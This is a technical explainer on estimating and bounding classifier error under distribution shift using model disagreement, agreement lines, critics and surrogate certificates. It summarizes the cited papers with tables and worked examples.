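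## Do the estimates hold under distribution shift and for pretrained models?

A *distribution shift* occurs when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data, such as when a hospital adopts a tumor detector trained on another hospital's slides. The developers then have labeled examples from the training distribution (the old data) but only unlabeled inputs from the shifted one (the new data). Disagreement still equals expected error on the new data if the ensemble of retrained models is calibrated there, but an ensemble that is well calibrated on the old data is often poorly calibrated on the new data.

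### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on PACS, a set of images in seven classes and four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. On each style, they trained five pairs of ResNet-50s, which they then tested on all four styles. The two models in a pair saw the same training images but differed in starting weights, data order and random alterations to the images. Some models started with entirely random weights. Others were *pretrained*, meaning they started with weights already trained to classify ImageNet, and only their last layer was random.

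| Training style → test style | Pretrained: error | Pretrained: disagreement | From scratch: error | From scratch: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings → photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% | 44.4% | 31.6% |
| Paintings → sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 65.2% | 55.1% |
| Cartoons → paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% | 69.1% | 41.9% |
| Cartoons → photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 40.7% |
| Photographs → paintings | 33.2% | 26.5% | 69.0% | 43.0% |
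| Photographs → cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 72.9% | 44.3% |
| Photographs → sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 78.2% | 23.9% |
| Sketches → paintings | 51.9% | 41.4% | 81.1% | 60.4% |

For pretrained networks, Jiang and colleagues count three failures among the twelve combinations of different styles: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs (52.0% error, 29.1% disagreement). A stricter count would include more, since disagreement was also 10 points below the error from sketches to paintings and about 7 points below it in two other cases. Disagreement was below the error in eleven of the twelve combinations.

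The failures are large enough to mislead a developer about which images are hardest. The pretrained networks that learned from photographs had about twice as much error on cartoons and sketches as on paintings, yet they disagreed most on paintings. On cartoons, disagreement was 46 points lower than error. By the exact identity for two models, this means that a typical pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 46% of the cartoons. Disagreement on sketches also had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across pairs, so an estimate from one pair would depend heavily on which pair was chosen.

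Pretraining mostly brought disagreement closer to error, which surprised Jiang and colleagues. They had expected pretrained networks to rely on the same features and so rarely disagree. For networks trained from scratch, disagreement was at least 10 points below error in every row of the table. Pretraining made the estimate worse only for the shift from photographs to cartoons, where it lowered error by 6 points and disagreement by 23.

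### A line in place of the equality

A developer can look at how agreement changes between old and new data instead of assuming that disagreement equals error on new data. This builds on Miller and colleagues' finding that, across many models, accuracy on new data is often an almost exact linear function of accuracy on old data. A developer who knew this line could use it to estimate any model's accuracy on new data, but finding the line requires labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Agreement, which is one minus the disagreement rate, can be measured without labels.

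The lines are straight on a *probit scale*, which replaces each proportion with the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Writing $\Phi^{-1}$ for this conversion, the procedure is:

1. Take several models and measure each one's accuracy on labeled old data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the unlabeled new data.
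3. Convert the agreement rates and fit a line, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{new agreement})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old agreement})+b$.
4. Check that the pairs lie close to the line.
5. Put each model's accuracy on old data into the same equation to estimate its accuracy on new data.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of the old data and 69.1% of the new data, which convert to 1 and 0.5. Another pair agrees on 97.7% and 90.3%, which convert to 2 and 1.3. The line through these points has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.3. A model with an accuracy of 93.3% on old data is at 1.5, so its estimated position on new data is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9. That corresponds to an accuracy of 81.6%, or a test error of 18.4%. (Two points always lie on a line, so a real application needs more pairs for step 4 to mean anything.)

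The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line, but the two do not have to be equal. If two models share many errors, they agree more often than either is right, but their agreement can still fall on the line, at a higher point. The models can therefore have different designs, and their ensemble does not have to be calibrated.

Baek and colleagues also give a refined version that uses the new agreement rates of the model in question. For two models $h$ and $h'$, subtracting the equation for agreement from the equation for accuracy removes the intercept:

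$$\text{mean new accuracy}=\text{new agreement}+a\,(\text{mean old accuracy}-\text{old agreement}),$$

with every quantity on the probit scale. Each pair gives one such equation, and with at least three models the equations determine every model's accuracy. If a pair agrees more often on new data than the line predicts, this version raises the estimates for those two models.

### How accurate is the line?

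Baek and colleagues tested the method on more than 20 shifts, using hundreds of networks. The table shows eight of them. CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets meant to be collected in the same way as the originals. Fog and snow are artificial effects added to CIFAR-10 images. The other three are satellite images from other years and regions (fMoW), tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) and wildlife photographs from other camera locations (iWildCam). The last three columns give the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for the refined line method, the confidence-threshold method discussed earlier, and agreement used directly as the estimate.

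| New data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, agreement | Line | Confidence threshold | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
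| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The line method was more accurate than agreement alone on every shift. Where the agreement rates followed a line, it was only slightly more accurate than the confidence threshold, although the threshold method did worse on models with low accuracy. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, and the estimates were off by about 5 points. A developer could have predicted this without labels, because step 4 would have shown scattered agreement rates.

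The error on CIFAR-10.2 is more worrying because step 4 does not detect it. Step 4 can show only that the agreement rates lie on a line, which they do almost perfectly, but accuracy follows a different line. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives an estimated accuracy of 87.6% on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The slopes of the two lines differ by more than chance would explain.

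Nobody knows why the two lines usually coincide for neural networks. Baek and colleagues also tested other kinds of classifier, including linear models, nearest neighbors and random forests. Accuracy followed a line for these too, but the agreement line had a different slope or intercept.

A developer without a large collection of models can compare copies of one network saved during a single training run. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, which is somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

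### When theory predicts a line

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) worked out when disagreement follows a line for a model simple enough to analyze exactly. They used a *random features model*, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second is trained. It predicts a number instead of a class, and disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution whose spread in different directions changes between the old and new data.

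Lee and colleagues compare networks of different widths. Suppose that two networks train on the same sample with different random first layers, that each has more hidden units than there are training examples, and that training has no penalty on large weights. In the limit of large networks and samples, their disagreement on distribution $j$ (old or new) is then a product,

$$\text{disagreement on } j=g(\text{width})\times v_j,$$

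where $g$ does not depend on the test inputs and $v_j$ does not depend on the width. Disagreement on new data is therefore always $v_{\text{new}}/v_{\text{old}}$ times disagreement on old data, which puts networks of every width on a line through zero. If each network trains on its own sample, disagreement includes an extra term that doesn't depend on width. The points still lie on a line with the same slope, but the line no longer has to pass through zero.

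Test error also follows a line with this slope, but its intercept can be different. For instance, if the disagreement and error lines both have slope 2 but have intercepts of 0 and 0.1, respectively, a model with an error of 0.1 on old data has an error of 0.3 on new data, while the disagreement line predicts 0.2.

The line is only approximate when large weights are penalized. It disappears if the networks have fewer hidden units than training examples, or if the two networks share their first layer and differ only in training data. The theory also does not explain why the two lines coincide for ordinary neural networks, because it is about random features models, and Baek and colleagues found that the lines do not coincide for those.

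Even when disagreement follows a straight line, error may not. Lee and colleagues tested this on real images, training random features models on 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, a small version of ImageNet and Camelyon17. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but error did not clearly do so, especially on the last two. They attribute this to changes in how labels depend on inputs, which affect error but not disagreement, because disagreement is measured without labels.

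### A critic that disagrees on purpose

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use may prefer an upper limit on its error to an estimate that is sometimes too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get such a limit by training a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it on new data.

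The reasoning starts from the fact that a model's error is its disagreement rate with the true labels. The rise in error from old to new data is therefore its disagreement with the true labels on new data minus its disagreement with them on old data. The true labels of the new data are unknown, but the critic can stand in for them as a pessimistic guess. For any critic $c$, the *disagreement discrepancy* is

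$$\Delta(c)=D_{\text{new}}(c)-D_{\text{old}}(c),$$

where $D(c)$ is the model's disagreement rate with the critic. If the true labels have a discrepancy no larger than the critic's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{new error}\le\text{old error}+\Delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}}+4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}.$$

The first two terms on the right are measured on samples of $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ inputs, and the last term allows for sampling error. Suppose a model's error on old data is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old data and 28% of the new data. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new inputs and $\delta=0.01$, the allowance is 3.4 points, so the limit is 10 + (28 − 3) + 3.4 = 38.4%. With only 68 new inputs, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the allowance would be about 19 points.

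The critic must be a fairly simple function. An unrestricted critic could recognize whether an image is old or new and disagree with the model on every new one, which would make the limit useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use a linear classifier that takes as its input either the features from the model's last hidden layer or just the raw scores for each class. On old data, the critic's training loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the model's predictions as labels. On new data, it is proportional to

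$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,s-\bar s}\big),$$

where $s$ is the critic's score for the class that the model predicted and $\bar s$ is its average score for the other classes. This loss falls as the critic moves away from the model's prediction. Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out inputs, which makes the limit more cautious.

The bound depends on the assumption that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's predictions are. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the critic is trained to make the model fail, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, and checking it for a particular shift would require the labels that the method is supposed to replace.

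### How often the limit holds

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. *Coverage* is the share of predictions for which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The last two columns are for *domain-adversarial training*, which uses unlabeled new images to make a network's features look the same for old and new data.

| Method | Coverage | Average distance from true error | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Average distance, domain-adversarial |
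|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points | 1.7% | 10.8 points |
| Confidence threshold | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 18.3% | 8.4 points |
| Critic using features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points |
| Critic using class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 75.0% | 9.4 points |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.3 points | 41.7% | 6.4 points |

The confidence methods underestimated error in most cases, and by more when the true error was higher. The critic's limits almost always held for ordinary training, but they were typically 15 points too high, so they can show that a model is safe enough only if its true error is well below the acceptable level. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin to the other methods, setting it on all but one of the datasets and testing it on the remaining one. The adjusted methods still missed their target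 coverage and were further from the true error than the critic was.

Domain-adversarial training can make the limit too low, as Rosenfeld and Garg worked out beforehand. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, guessing that an input is new when the critic disagrees with the model and old when it agrees is right a fraction $(1+\Delta)/2$ of the time, where $\Delta$ is the discrepancy. If the training has made old and new features so similar that no such guess can be right more than 55% of the time, the discrepancy is at most 0.1. The limit then adds at most 10 points to the error on old inputs, plus the sampling allowance, even if the true error has risen by 40.

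### Inputs that could be old or new

New data usually includes some inputs that could just as well have come from the old data. For example, a camera in a new forest also photographs ordinary deer in good light. The critic is trained to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it on new data, so these inputs give it conflicting training signals. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary.

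Their solution is to train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then multiply each new input's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the input is new. A deer photograph with a probability of 0.2 counts a fifth as much as one that is clearly new. For a given critic, this weighting doesn't tighten the bound in theory. In practice, training with it produces a critic that agrees with the model more often where the old and new data overlap, and Mishra and Liu report tighter bounds than the original method's, with coverage still reliable.

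The refinement also assumes that mistakes in the overlap contribute no more to the error on new data than to the error on old data. Mishra and Liu justify this by noting that the model saw plenty of similar examples in training. But the assumption can fail even when the model is equally accurate on the overlapping parts of both datasets, because the contribution also depends on how much of each dataset is in the overlap. If the overlap contains 20% of the old data and 50% of the new data, and the model is wrong on 5% of it in both cases, it contributes 1 percentage point to the old error and 2.5 percentage points to the new error.

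Mishra and Liu also state what happens when the correct label for the same input can change, for example because two hospitals define a condition differently. The limit then needs an extra term, the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach on the old and new data together. Estimating this term requires labels for the new data, so in practice they follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming it is zero.

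### Ranking models on 29 shifts

Researchers had mostly tested their estimates on different models and datasets, which made the results hard to compare. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, 27 with images and two with text, using 1,444 trained models. It left out methods that require extra training, so it does not cover critics. Its one agreement method uses the agreement line.

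The main score is Spearman's rank correlation between a method's accuracy estimates and the models' true accuracies. It is 1 if the method puts the models in exactly the right order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. The table compares the agreement method to the confidence threshold and to COTT, which measures how far a model's predictions on new data are from the distribution of labels in the old data.

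| New data | Agreement | Confidence threshold | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| RxRx1 (cells from other laboratory batches) | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.885 |
| PACS | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.636 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 0.433 | 0.841 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen to be hard) | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.530 |
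| CelebA (blond men) | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 |

Agreement ranked the models better than the confidence threshold did on 18 of the 29 datasets, worse on 10 and equally well on one. But its average correlation was slightly lower (0.67 against 0.68) because its failures were more severe. On Camelyon17, someone who chose the model with the highest predicted accuracy would probably have picked one of the worst. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, and much less well on natural shifts.

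All ten methods had trouble when a shortcut that worked on the training data stopped working. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces, and most of the blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently classify blond men as not blond. Retraining does not reveal these mistakes, because a model retrained on the same data is likely to learn the same shortcut and repeat them. Small or unusual groups do not cause this problem by themselves. When Yu and colleagues scored each class of PACS separately, the correlations for agreement were between 0.68 and 0.92.

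### A good ranking can come with a bad estimate

Yu and colleagues also conclude that agreement does not necessarily depend on calibration to work. The class-aggregated calibration error was much higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1 (0.979 against 0.926).

This is consistent with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which concerns the size of the error, not the ranking of the models. Suppose three models have errors of 20%, 30% and 40%, and disagreement rates of 5%, 8% and 11%. The rank correlation is 1, but disagreement underestimates the third model's error by 29 percentage points. Poor calibration can produce this pattern if it lowers every model's disagreement by a similar factor.

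Baek and colleagues' results on RxRx1 show the same difference. When they used agreement directly as an estimate of accuracy, it was off by 8.69 points on average, while the line method was off by 0.27. The line method uses known accuracies on old data to correct the level of the estimate, so it can work even when calibration fails. A developer needs only the ranking to choose among models, but also needs the level to decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

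### Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Many developers now start from a large pretrained model and train it briefly on their own task (*fine-tuning*). Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) start with the same knowledge and gaps. If fine-tuning changes them only slightly, they may share almost all their errors, and their disagreement will then underestimate their error rate.

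*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Mehra et al., 2024) compared three ways to make such models differ: new random weights for the last layer, a different data order, and a different subset of the training data. Across image and text tasks, only new last-layer weights reliably made agreement and accuracy follow the same line. For networks trained from scratch, by contrast, the source of randomness hardly mattered. Models fine-tuned from several checkpoints with different pretraining data could also work.

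This may partly explain why pretrained networks did fairly well on PACS, since each had its own random last layer. But the large failures from photographs to cartoons and sketches also occurred with random last layers. A new last layer can make two networks weigh their features differently, but it can't add features that pretraining didn't produce.

The type of pretraining also affects how well each method works. Yu and colleagues found that on PACS, agreement ranked models best when they had been pretrained on labeled images. The confidence threshold and COTT did better with pretraining that doesn't rely directly on class labels, such as matching images to captions. A developer who changes the pretrained model may therefore need to reconsider how to estimate its error.

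### Language models

For text classifiers, the evidence resembles that for images. On the two text datasets in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, agreement had the highest rank correlation of the methods tested, at 0.810 for predicting the ratings of product reviews by new authors and 0.818 for detecting toxic comments. These results show how well agreement ranks small collections of models (39 and 30), but not that it gives the right error rate.

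Retraining a large general-purpose language model to measure disagreement would usually cost far too much. Giving the same questions to another company's model is much easier, but the theory for retrained models does not cover this method. The generalization disagreement equality concerns two independent runs of one training procedure, which have the same expected error. Two different products can have very different errors, and their disagreement rate is at least as large as the difference. For example, a model with an error of 5% and one with an error of 25% must disagree on at least 20% of the questions, so using their disagreement rate to estimate the better model's error would give at least four times the true value.

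Shared errors cause the opposite problem. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' comparison of 71 language models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The exact identity shows what this rate would imply for two models that each have an error of 20%:

| Share of each model's errors on questions the other also gets wrong | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Exactly one wrong | Disagreement rate |
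|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 24% | 27.2% |
| 62.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 8% | 14.4% |

Disagreement equals error only at an overlap of 62.5%, and there is no reason to expect different products to have that overlap. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, so disagreement may understate error most among the best models. Models from different companies can be trained on much of the same text, and one may be trained on another's answers.

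Disagreement between different language models can still help find mistakes, since a person with limited time could first check the questions on which the models differ. But this would miss every mistake the models share.

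## Can disagreement give a guarantee instead of an estimate?

An estimate of test error can be close in most experiments and still be far too low for a particular model, as it was for the networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. An upper bound comes with a stated confidence. A procedure that gives 99% bounds, for example, produces a bound below the true error in at most 1% of random draws of the data. The bound can still be far above the true error. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it rules nothing out, such as a bound of 100% on the error.

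Disagreement alone cannot give a useful upper bound, because two models can share any number of errors. It can if labels limit the error of one of the two models. For any models $f$ and $h$ on the same distribution,

$$\text{error of } f\;\le\;\text{error of } h+\text{disagreement rate of } f \text{ and } h.$$

Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too, or $h$ is right and the models disagree. If $h$ is wrong on 5% of inputs and the models disagree on 3%, then $f$ is wrong on at most 8%. The 5% already includes the errors the models share. This bound does not require calibration, and the two models can have different designs.

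### Co-validation

Disagreement gives a lower bound on error even without labels. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, studied two-class problems in which the same procedure trains two models on independent samples. As before, two such models disagree on input $x$ with probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$, where $e_x$ is the share of models that misclassify it. Averaging over inputs gives an expected disagreement $d$ of at most $2e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the expected test error. Solving for $e$ gives

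$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}\;\le\;e\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

A disagreement of 18% therefore puts the error between 10% and 90%. The lower limit is slightly higher than the 9% lower limit that holds for any two models. The upper limit is never below 50%, so it rarely helps.

The derivation needs independent training samples because it multiplies the probability that one model is wrong on an input by the probability that the other is right. Two models that each misclassify 10% of inputs, but never the same ones, disagree on 20%, and the formula would wrongly put their error at 11.3% or more. Training both models on the same sample instead lowers disagreement, so the lower limit remains true but becomes weaker.

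Madani and colleagues also proved that the variance of test error across training samples is at most $d/2$. This limit can be very loose, since a disagreement of 18% allows a standard deviation of up to 30 percentage points.

Madani and colleagues used the larger of the lower limit and the training error as their estimate, to detect learners that agree only because they always give the same answer. This can still fail if a learner memorizes its training examples and gives one fixed answer to everything else.

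They tested the estimate with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on eight tasks. When the training examples were a random sample, the estimate was too low on every task, and cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the labeled data and testing on the rest) did better. Disagreement did better when an algorithm had chosen the most informative examples to label. Such examples tend to be hard, so cross-validation overestimates the error on ordinary inputs, while disagreement can be measured on ordinary inputs directly. In 26 experiments of this kind, choosing a model by disagreement did better than leave-one-out cross-validation in 18 and worse in 6.

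### Adding a certificate to the disagreement

To get an upper bound, someone has to limit the error of the second model. Kääriäinen (2005), in *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data*, did this with cross-validation. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extended the approach to deep networks. They call the model of interest the target and the second model the surrogate. The procedure is:

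1. Set aside unlabeled inputs that neither model has used in training.
2. Train a surrogate whose error can be bounded using labeled training data.
3. Count the unlabeled inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree.
4. Convert this count into an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
5. Add this limit to the bound on the surrogate's error.

The theorem behind step 4 covers the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, so its average is the test error. If the models disagree on $k$ of $m$ unlabeled inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of those inputs,

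$$\text{error of } f\le\text{error of } h+\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta).$$

The last term is the *binomial tail inversion*, the largest true rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta)=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}p^i(1-p)^{m-i}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

Suppose the models agree on all of 1,000 inputs and $\delta$ is 0.01. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no disagreements is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This equals 0.01 when $p$ is 0.0046, so at 99% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.46%. With 10 disagreements, the limit is about 2.0%, twice the observed rate.

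*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses the same formula to bound a classifier's error from the number of mistakes it makes on a labeled test set of $m$ examples. When the classifier makes no mistakes, Langford approximates the bound as $\ln(1/\delta)/m$.

The surrogate's certificate can also fail, so the two failure probabilities add up. If each is 0.5%, the final bound holds with 99% confidence. Every term in the bound can be computed, whereas Johnson and Zhang's bound on the generalization gap depends on an unknown mutual information.

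The method needs labels to bound cross-entropy loss instead of error. When a predicted probability is close to zero, a small change in it can change the loss a great deal, so a bound based only on differences between predictions is usually vacuous. For this loss, Bazinet and colleagues therefore compare the two models' losses on labeled examples.

### Ways to certify a surrogate

The simplest surrogate is a *random coreset* model, which is trained on a random part of the labeled data and tested on the rest.

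Other methods limit how closely the surrogate could have fitted chance features of its training data:

- *Sample compression* applies to a model that can be rebuilt from a few of its training examples. The bound uses its errors on the remaining examples, with an allowance for the choice of those few. Pick-To-Learn is a training algorithm designed for this.
- *Model compression* applies to a model with a short description in bits. There are few such models, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data well by luck.
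- *PAC-Bayes* bounds apply to a model that draws its weights at random from a distribution. The bound increases with the KL divergence between this distribution and one fixed before seeing the data.

### How tight are the bounds?

Bazinet and colleagues certified a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement on 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

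| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual test error of the target | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate: random coreset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate: PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate: model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate: Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Surrogate: best non-random coreset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| No surrogate: partition-based bound | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| No surrogate: norm-based bound | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

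The norm-based bound depends on the size of the network's weights and is vacuous by an enormous margin. The partition-based bound in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) divides the space of examples into regions. Than and Phan report non-vacuous results for every network they evaluated, including ImageNet models with 600 million weights. But Bazinet and colleagues argue that choosing the regions by clustering the training data, as Than and Phan do, seems to violate the conditions of the theorem. With regions chosen from separate data, the bound was little better than the 90% error of random guessing.

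The tightest surrogate, the random coreset, relies on labeled examples left out of its training, and such examples also matter a great deal for the PAC-Bayes and model compression surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate was first trained on 60% or 70% of the training set, and the model compression surrogate on half of it. Their certificates used only the remaining data. For model compression, the later training improved the network only slightly, if at all, so its certificate was close to an ordinary test on new labeled images.

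### Disagreement always counts as error

The bound adds every disagreement to the error, even when the target is right and the surrogate is wrong. Before any allowance for sampling, it exceeds the target's true error by exactly

$$2\,P(\text{only the surrogate is wrong})+P(\text{both are wrong, in different ways}).$$

An input that only the surrogate misclassifies adds to the bound twice, once as a surrogate error and once as a disagreement, but adds nothing to the target's error. On CIFAR-10, the model compression surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, compared with 5.84% for the target, so only the surrogate must have been wrong on at least 9.1% of the images. Those images account for over 18 of the 29 percentage points between the bound and the true error.

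A more accurate surrogate helps only up to a point. If two retrained networks have equal error and their disagreement rate also equals that error, adding the surrogate's error to the disagreement rate gives twice the error, which would be about 11.7% for the CIFAR-10 network. In that case, disagreement is a good estimate of test error, but the upper bound is at least twice as high as necessary.

One could also train the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabeled inputs. Using the same inputs to train the surrogate and measure its disagreement makes the bound looser, because the bound has to hold for every surrogate that training could have produced. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models that classified product reviews as positive or negative, and bounded each model's error below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

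### Checking a quantized or updated model

The inequality is more useful for checking whether a changed model is much worse than the original. One such change is *quantization*, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that the network needs less memory and runs faster. The quantized model's error can exceed the original's by at most their disagreement rate, so we can bound the increase without labels. For DistilBERT and GPT-2, two small language models fine-tuned on the product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues found 4-bit versions whose error could differ from the original's by at most about 2 percentage points. The tightest bounds were for 8-bit versions, while reducing all the weights to 2 bits greatly harmed performance.

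This check bounds only the change in error. If the original model is wrong on 30% of inputs, a quantized copy that almost never disagrees with it is also wrong on about 30%.

When disagreement is too high to rule out a harmful change, a developer can label only the inputs on which the models differ. Inputs on which they agree cannot affect the difference in error, whatever their true classes. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact in a test that stays valid even if the developer checks the result continuously and stops at any time. For a given precision, the number of labels the test needs is roughly the disagreement rate times the number needed when labeling every sampled input.

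In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of the tests of harmless updates needed no labels. The rest needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labeling every sampled input. Storing a classifier's final layer at 4-bit or 8-bit precision barely changed its accuracy, but halving the rank of that layer's weight matrix lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, and the test detected this drop.

### Would a labeled test set do better?

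For the CIFAR-10 network, even a small labeled test set would give a tighter bound than the best surrogate did. If a model with an error near 5.84% makes 6 mistakes on 100 labeled images, binomial tail inversion gives an upper limit of about 14% at 99% confidence, compared with 17.36% for the random coreset. With 58 mistakes on 1,000 images, the limit is about 7.8%. On MNIST, 5 mistakes on 1,000 images give a limit of 1.3%, compared with 1.79%.

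The test images must be new to the target, so the developer has to collect more labels or train on fewer. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, measured this trade-off. They trained one classifier on 90% of the labeled data and tested it on the rest. They then trained a final classifier on all the labels and bounded its error by adding its disagreement with the first classifier to the first classifier's error.

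| Task and classifier | Error, 90% of labels | Bound, 90% of labels | Error, all labels | Bound, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, support vector machine | 1.72% | 2.09% | 1.65% | 2.84% |
| Covtype, decision tree | 5.69% | 5.91% | 5.45% | 11.98% |

Using all the labels improved both classifiers slightly but loosened their bounds. The decision tree's bound loosened much more. Its predictions changed on many inputs when the training data changed, even though its error barely changed.

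The surrogate method is therefore most useful when a model has already trained on every available label and new ones are hard to get. The developer can train a surrogate on half of the old labels, test it on the other half, and compare it with the existing model on unlabeled inputs. The comparison doesn't need many unlabeled inputs. In an experiment on MNIST, the bound varied widely with fewer than 1,000 unlabeled images but improved only marginally with more.

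The labeled and unlabeled data must come from the same distribution. A certificate obtained on photographs doesn't limit the surrogate's error on cartoons, so adding the disagreement rate on cartoons to that certificate gives no guarantee for cartoons. Rosenfeld and Garg use a critic that gives a bound under distribution shift, but only with an extra assumption about the true labels.
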